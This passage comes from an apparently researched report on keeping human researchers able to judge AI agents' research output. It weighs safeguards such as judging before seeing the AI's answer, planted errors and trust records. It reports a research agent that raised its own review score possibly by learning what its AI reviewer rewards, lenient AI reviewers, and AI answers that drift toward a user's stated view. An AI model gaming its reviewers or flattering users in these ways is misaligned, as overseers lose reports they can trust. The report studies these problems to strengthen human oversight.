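The agents in those experiments often settled on the same kind of method. For example, 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This didn't obviously hurt the results, since runs that explored a wider range of ideas did not score higher. But if the agents missed something that the benchmarks don't test, the scores would not reflect it.

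Something similar may be happening across science. In an analysis of 41.3 million papers, Hao and colleagues found a slightly smaller range of topics among scientists who used AI. *Position* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026), which argues for studying scientists and AI agents as teams, cites this analysis, as Bisht and colleagues did.

A field can study fewer topics without its researchers losing skill. Suppose ten researchers each study a different problem, then use AI to work on the same three. Each now has broader experience, but the group has abandoned seven problems. Anthropic's staff reported that their own work had broadened in this way, with backend engineers building user interfaces, for example. Researchers could also lose judgment while still covering all the same topics.

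Emami and colleagues also mention a more direct sign of poor checking among AI researchers. A review after publication found 100 made-up citations in 51 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. Anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, so the authors and reviewers probably had the skill to find these errors but didn't look, or didn't look carefully enough. Nobody knows how many false citations reviewers did catch, so their catch rate is unknown.

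Emami and colleagues warn that overreliance may deskill scientists, especially junior ones. Their evidence is indirect and includes Shen and Tamkin's one-hour trial and a study suggesting that younger people are more inclined to let AI think for them.

### Whether anyone has tested researchers over time

None of these studies tested the same researchers' judgment without AI at two points in time, so they cannot show whether the worries of Anthropic's staff are well founded or exaggerated, or whether those who feel no loss are mistaken.

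METR's data come closest to a test of whether relying on AI weakens people's unaided work. Ten programmers did some tasks without AI both in a trial in early 2025 and in another that began that August. METR has published the data from both trials, so in principle someone could check whether the programmers' unaided work had slowed down. But the programmers chose different tasks each time, and in the second trial some held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. The trials also measured time, not judgment, so a programmer who worked as fast as before could have been missing more errors.

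## Ways to keep researchers able to judge AI output, and how well they have been tested

Laboratories can start protecting their researchers' judgment before anyone has measured how fast it fades, but the right safeguard depends on the problem. A researcher who defers too readily to an AI agent may only need to think about the question before seeing the agent's answer. That won't help a researcher who has lost the skill to judge the answer or never had it.

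| Safeguard | Main target | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Deference | Randomised experiments, with mixed results |
| AI-off practice | Deskilling | Expert opinion and indirect evidence |
| Feedback on how much people delegate | Never-skilling and deskilling | One large experiment on fractions |
| AI critics | Errors that people miss, whatever the reason | Mixed results from a few cases |
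| Planted errors | Deference, and loss of skill at finding errors | Routine use in airports |
| Trust records | Deference | Indirect |
| Replication without AI | Deskilling | Untested proposal |
| Apprenticeships | Never-skilling | Indirect, from trials on learning |
| Condensed sets of papers | More research than people can read | Untested proposal |

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its answer. In a research team, a reviewer could write down what she thinks the raw results show before opening the agent's interpretation. If the two interpretations differ, she has a specific question to investigate.

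Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of forcing on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under forcing, they had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table gives the share of questions on which people picked the right ingredient to replace:

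| Questions | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing led people to follow fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions, 48% instead of 64%. But when the AI was wrong, they still did far worse than people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have lowered it by roughly five points on the questions the AI got right. A safety team might accept that drop, because approving a flawed result can do more harm than rechecking a sound one.

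The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people commit to an answer first over making them wait 30 seconds. People also did worse in cases where the AI was wrong when they liked and trusted the system more. A laboratory that let its staff choose the most pleasant version might therefore end up with one that does little to help them catch the AI's mistakes.

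Buçinca and colleagues report that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helped others. This was true for the full task, which included choosing a substitute ingredient, but the two groups improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 percentage points) at picking the ingredient to replace.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can add to people's mental load and make them perform worse.

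Researchers will probably start to click through a prompt that appears on every output without thinking about it. If a written judgment takes ten minutes, writing one for each of 200 outputs takes about 33 hours. A team could reserve written judgments for the results that its safety assessment relies on.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can also make people stubborn. In the ear disease study, where clinicians gave their own diagnosis first, senior clinicians who rejected the AI's answer were wrong more often than right. A reviewer who disagrees with an agent should therefore look for a test that would settle the question, not just defend her initial judgment.

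A researcher should also keep her answer from the AI until it has given its own. Otherwise the AI may adapt its answer to hers, and their agreement will be weak evidence that she is right. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) includes a workflow in which the AI reviews the whole case and ranks the possible diagnoses before the clinician shares any reasoning.

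Judging first gives a reviewer a little practice each time, so it might also slow deskilling, but the experiments above measured only immediate decisions. Judging first can't help someone who doesn't know how to read the raw results.

### Practising with the AI switched off

In their letter about the Polish colonoscopy study, van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation without AI to maintain unaided skill. They also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest regular sessions without AI for trainees and structured tests of competence.

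Practising without AI resembles hand-flying practice for pilots, which has some indirect support. The evidence from the colonoscopy studies is less clear. The Polish endoscopists kept doing many procedures without AI, so if AI caused their decline, that practice failed to prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists also kept working without AI and did not decline. Neither study compared doctors who practised without AI with doctors who never did, so a hospital can't tell from them whether the practice works.

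The fullest official guidance comes from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, set out its six recommendations:

1. Doctors should be competent at ordinary endoscopy before they use AI.
2. They should understand the basic concepts of AI.
3. Educational programmes should include practical training on approved systems.
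4. Doctors should know about biases such as automation bias and its opposite, unreasonable distrust of AI.
5. They should learn not to rely on AI alone for decisions.
6. Hospitals should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce AI.

Between 90% and 99% of the voting experts agreed with each recommendation, but such agreement doesn't show that a curriculum works. The society had too few prospective studies to grade the evidence in its usual way, and Mori and colleagues say no study had tested training in how to interact with AI, in endoscopy or elsewhere. Several members of the group had financial ties to companies that make endoscopy equipment or AI.

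According to the curriculum, a "washout period" without AI might be needed to observe how AI has affected doctors' abilities, and hospitals may consider withdrawing a system if it has unwanted effects. The curriculum doesn't prescribe AI-off sessions.

The sixth recommendation may be the most useful for alignment teams. Many started using AI without first testing their staff, but they can still take a baseline for each new task before handing it to AI. A team that plans to let agents interpret experiments next year could test how well its researchers interpret them now.

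A laboratory could also measure unaided skill without setting aside whole days, by withholding AI from randomly chosen tasks. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), each physician made treatment decisions for four to six difficult cases, with AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case. Five sepsis experts had scored every possible decision in advance. Without AI, the physicians' decisions varied widely in quality and were often poor.

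A research team could copy this by hiding the agent's interpretation of a random fifth of results from the reviewer. Random selection prevents reviewers from saving the hard cases for the AI, as some of METR's programmers did. A single case provides almost no information about an individual, but the team can combine many cases. A low score could still reflect reduced effort as well as lost skill, since the reviewer will have been using AI minutes earlier.

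Practice without AI could fail if it covers the wrong skills. Writing code by hand every other Friday would mostly maintain the ability to write code. The pilots' results suggest that a team should also practise working out what is going on, for example by interpreting confusing results that nobody has explained to them.

### Showing people how much they delegate

People might delegate less to AI if they knew what they lost by it. Schneider (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 704 people did fraction problems, most of them with an assistant that gave solutions only on request. Some received feedback explaining what delegating the work meant for them, and some received a reward for relying on the assistant less.

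The feedback roughly halved the odds that people asked for an answer (odds ratio 0.47). If half of people would normally ask, about a third would ask with the feedback. The feedback also raised their odds of success on the test by about half (odds ratio 1.51). If people would normally get 60% of the test right, they would get about 69% right with the feedback. The reward had no effect on either outcome.

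This is one of the stronger results for any safeguard, and the safeguard didn't require taking the AI away. But fraction problems are very different from research, and people can get used to a message they see every day. A researcher may also have good reason to delegate a task even when she knows she will learn less.

Giving people feedback at work on how much they delegate to AI would require a way to measure delegation. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure for software developers and compares it with their recall of the system they had just built. Higher scores correlated with poorer recall (r = −0.44), but only after the researchers excluded a cluster containing 30% of users. One developer in that cluster scored 0.65 and still understood the system well enough.

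A threshold based on the other 70% would therefore misjudge some people. It would also be a poor target for managers to set, because how much a researcher delegates matters less than what she delegates. She could raise her score without harming her judgment by handing over all her plotting, and her score might hardly rise if she handed over one decision about what a result means.

### AI critics and their false alarms

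AI systems can produce research faster than people can read it. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FARS that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, about one every 2.3 hours. The obvious response is to have another AI system criticise each paper and show a person which parts to check.

There is some evidence that critics will help most when their objections are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

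Kong and colleagues warn that automated reviews can be coherent but too lenient, or open to manipulation. They describe a system, ARIS, that raised its draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight by repeatedly reviewing and revising it. The higher score could mean that the draft improved or that the system learned what its reviewer rewards. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had similar problems. One AI reviewer was lenient, and another made the real faults hard to pick out from minor ones.

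False alarms become a bigger problem as research improves. Suppose a critic flags 80% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones. With invented numbers:

| Situation | Flawed outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 outputs, 5% flawed | 8 of 10 | 19 of 190 | 30% |
| 400 outputs, 1.25% flawed | 4 of 5 | about 40 of 395 | 9% |

The critic is equally good in both rows, but in the second, ten out of eleven flags are false alarms, so a reviewer could reasonably start to skim them. *Who Does What?* mentions the same problem, "alert fatigue", among physicians, and Mori and colleagues list reducing false alarms as a possible way to reduce automation bias.

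Researchers who use a critic to check an AI assistant can come to depend on the critic too. Suppose a reviewer and a critic would each find 80% of errors alone, and their misses are unrelated. Together they could find 96%. But if the reviewer reads only the flagged passages and wrongly dismisses one real error in ten, she finds 72%, less than the 80% she would find alone. The mammogram readers who looked less at cancers the AI had not flagged show how this could happen.

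To avoid this, a reviewer could list her own objections before she sees the critic's. That takes longer than reading flags, but it lets the team see which errors only she finds. If there are few, her separate reading adds little on that kind of task, and the team can drop it. The team could also plant a few errors that the critic is known to miss, to check whether reviewers still read what it hasn't flagged.

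### Planted errors, from airports to research review

Airport screeners have the same problem as a team reviewing mostly sound research, since almost every bag is harmless. Rare targets are harder to detect, and screeners who miss a real weapon may never find out. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of passengers' bags.

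Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that threat image projection shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback and measures how many threats they find. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work.

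An alignment team could similarly have someone who isn't reviewing the work change a label, remove a failed run or overstate a conclusion, and record each change in a sealed list. After the review, the team would count how many changes the reviewers found, tell them what they missed, and restore the originals before anyone used the results in a safety assessment.

The team should also count objections to work that nobody altered. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect catch rate by objecting to everything.

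Measuring a catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If reviewers find 40 of 50, the rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, the team would need in each period about 82 planted errors, and about 435 to detect a fall from 95% to 90%.

These calculations treat each planted error as independent. If one reviewer sees many of them, or many involve the same mistake, the team will need more planted errors.

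Planting that many errors would change how reviewers read. If a team has 200 outputs, ten of them with real errors, planting one error in each of 82 sound outputs would raise the share with errors from 5% to 46%. Reviewers who expect a mistake in about half the outputs will read more carefully than they otherwise would. This improves the review, but it makes the measured catch rate a poor guide to what they would catch if errors were rare.

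The team could spread the planted errors over a longer period or over many reviewers. Ten reviewers with eight or nine errors each would give a reasonable estimate for the team, though not for any one person. Detecting a decline would take longer, but the work would stay closer to normal.

Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from one European airport, where screeners normally found 88% of the projected threats. The raters judged 34% of the images unrealistic because the threat looked wrongly placed or no terrorist would hide it there. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse.

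Of the threats added to loose items in a tray, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those added inside bags. Since unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, the hit rate probably overstates how many real weapons screeners would find. Screeners could also learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons.

The measure is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more projected threats also do better on a certification test of threat detection. But the study tested how realistic the images were, not whether projecting them makes screeners better at finding real threats.

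Researchers would find it harder to plant realistic errors. A screener knows roughly what a gun looks like, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make mistakes that no human researcher would think of. People who invent errors for a test will tend to invent the kind humans make, so reviewers could score well on the test and still miss the errors peculiar to AI agents.

One solution is to reuse real AI errors. When a check exposes a mistake in an agent's work, the team could save the original version and give it to reviewers who haven't seen it. These errors are realistic, but the collection would contain only mistakes that someone caught.

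Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would show which kinds of error each kind of review misses. The exercise is still a proposal, and agents told to hide errors may make different ones from agents trying to do good work.

Fuzzy questions need another source for the answer key. Bowkis and colleagues propose using questions that experts can judge easily but non-experts can't, or completed research whose results came out too late to be in the AI's training data. A team could use the completed research to test whether its reviewers believe a persuasive but wrong interpretation.

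### Keeping a record of trust

A reviewer needs to know how often an agent is right on each kind of task, and general impressions are unreliable. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of a feedback loop in which people overestimate how much AI helps them, so they use it more, which makes their estimates worse. It suggests that making these estimates more accurate could reduce over-reliance.

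A trust record is one way to keep researchers able to judge AI output. Before the team checks an output, the reviewer writes down the probability that it will pass. The check might be a rerun with new random seeds, a test on data the agent was not given, or a close reading by a colleague. Afterwards, the reviewer records a 1 if the output passed and a 0 if it failed.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

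Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a reviewer forecasts a 90% chance of survival for each of ten pieces of code, and nine survive. Each piece that survives adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and the one that fails adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The reviewer's score is the average, (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09.

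She is equally confident about ten of the agent's interpretations, but only six survive:

| Ten outputs of each kind | Forecast for each | Survived | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 90% | 9 | 0.09 |
| Interpretations | 90% | 6 | 0.33 |
| Interpretations, if she had said 60% | 60% | 6 | 0.24 |

Her trust in the code is well calibrated, but she trusts the interpretations too much. She would have scored better on the interpretations by saying 50% every time. If she had pooled all 20 outputs, she would have scored 0.21 and missed the difference.

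Calibration alone isn't enough for reviewers to know when to overrule the AI. They also need to be able to tell which code is likely to fail. The reviewer gave all ten pieces of code the same 90% chance of working, so her estimates didn't distinguish the bad one from the rest. If she had given the nine good ones 95% and the bad one 30%, her score would have been about 0.01.

Keeping the record takes a minute or so per forecast, plus time for the checks. Some of the checks should be on randomly chosen outputs, because checking only those that look suspicious will make the agent seem worse than it is. Ten outputs are too few, since six of ten passing is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. When a new model arrives, the record for the old one may no longer apply.

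Trust records work only where a check exists and is more reliable than the reviewer's first impression. If the check is a colleague who shares the reviewer's blind spots, the colleague would confirm her mistakes and she would get an excellent score. For an overall safety assessment, there may be no outcome to record until it is too late.

### Replication, apprenticeships and condensed research

As one safeguard, a team could have people replicate a few of its agents' results without AI. They would get the question but not the agents' code or conclusion, design their own experiment, and compare answers at the end. This would give experienced researchers practice at the whole job, including the decisions an agent would otherwise make for them.

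Replication is too slow to be the main defence against errors. Suppose a team produces 200 outputs, 5% of them flawed, and replicates five chosen at random. There is only about a 23% chance that any of the five is flawed. The team would do better to replicate the results that its safety assessment depends on most, plus one or two chosen at random to look for errors it might otherwise miss.

The replication may also be less independent than it looks. If the researchers use the same benchmark and theory as the agents, they can repeat the same mistake by hand.

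Junior researchers need a different approach because they have no skill to maintain yet. In an apprenticeship, they would run and debug experiments and read the raw transcripts themselves before supervising agents. Richardson and colleagues argue that nobody learns to prove theorems by reading finished proofs. They propose auditing how people work, including whether someone tries several approaches and revises them after a failure. A supervisor who saw only the final report could not tell whether the apprentice or the AI assistant had done this.

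Apprenticeships have some indirect support from the randomised trials in which students learned more from hints than from ready-made answers. But in other trials people learned more with AI than without it, so a total ban might slow apprentices down for no benefit. Mori and colleagues likewise could not say whether endoscopy trainees should use AI from the start or only after they have learned the basics.

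Asking junior and senior researchers to explain their work is a test that is easier to run. Before accepting an important result, a team could apply Mirończuk's standard by holding a short oral examination in which the researcher defends her claims without AI. This might expose someone who had approved a paper without understanding it, but it could also reward people who argue well, even when their conclusions are wrong.

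None of these methods helps if there is too much to read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest "compactification", in which an agent periodically condenses a large body of research into a few papers that people could read closely. The agent would write new papers rather than pick the best existing ones, because a selection would require people to trust its judgment about which papers matter.

A second agent would read only the condensed papers and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The condensed set would score higher if those predictions were more accurate, and developers could train agents to raise that score. People would have fewer papers to combine into a safety assessment, and so fewer hidden connections between them to worry about.

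The score measures whether the condensed papers preserve the original conclusions, not whether those conclusions are true. If the original papers all rest on a mistaken theory, a perfect summary will too. Training could also produce papers that suit AI readers better than people. Before relying on the method, a team could condense research with known errors and see whether people find more of them in the condensed version or in the original.

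Condensed papers could keep people informed, but they give no practice at running experiments.

### The cost in speed

Most of these safeguards slow research down. Practice without AI reduces a researcher's output more when the AI helps her more. If she gets twice as much done with AI, working without it one day in ten reduces her output by 5%. If she gets eight times as much done, the loss is almost 9%. The loss can never be more than 10%, so a laboratory can decide in advance how much output it is willing to lose.

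A laboratory under competitive pressure may still refuse to adopt these measures, because managers can see the lost output every week, while a decline in judgment may go unnoticed for years, as it did at the accounting firm. The pressure to review quickly will probably be strongest just before a release, when the team is finishing its safety assessment and careful review matters most.

Staff may not follow a written rule about AI-off days when a deadline is close. Mirończuk cites a study by He and Bu in which about 70% of journals had policies on AI use, but only about 0.1% of the articles examined disclosed any. Some of the other articles will have involved no AI use, or none that had to be disclosed, but He and Bu found signs of much wider use than was disclosed.

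A team could save resources by testing its reviewers before investing in practice. Hiding the AI's interpretations from them and planting a modest number of errors would show where they are weak. If they do well on code but badly on interpretation, the team can let agents write the code and spend its time without AI on interpretation. It could also concentrate the most demanding safeguards on the people who approve the safety assessment, though their eventual successors will need the same training.

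Regulation may be another way to deal with competition. Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, so airports there can't save money by dropping it. Regulators could likewise require every AI developer to test its reviewers, but they would first need a test that reflects the errors agents make. If the planted errors were too easy to spot, the requirement would waste everyone's time and might make poor reviewers look safe.
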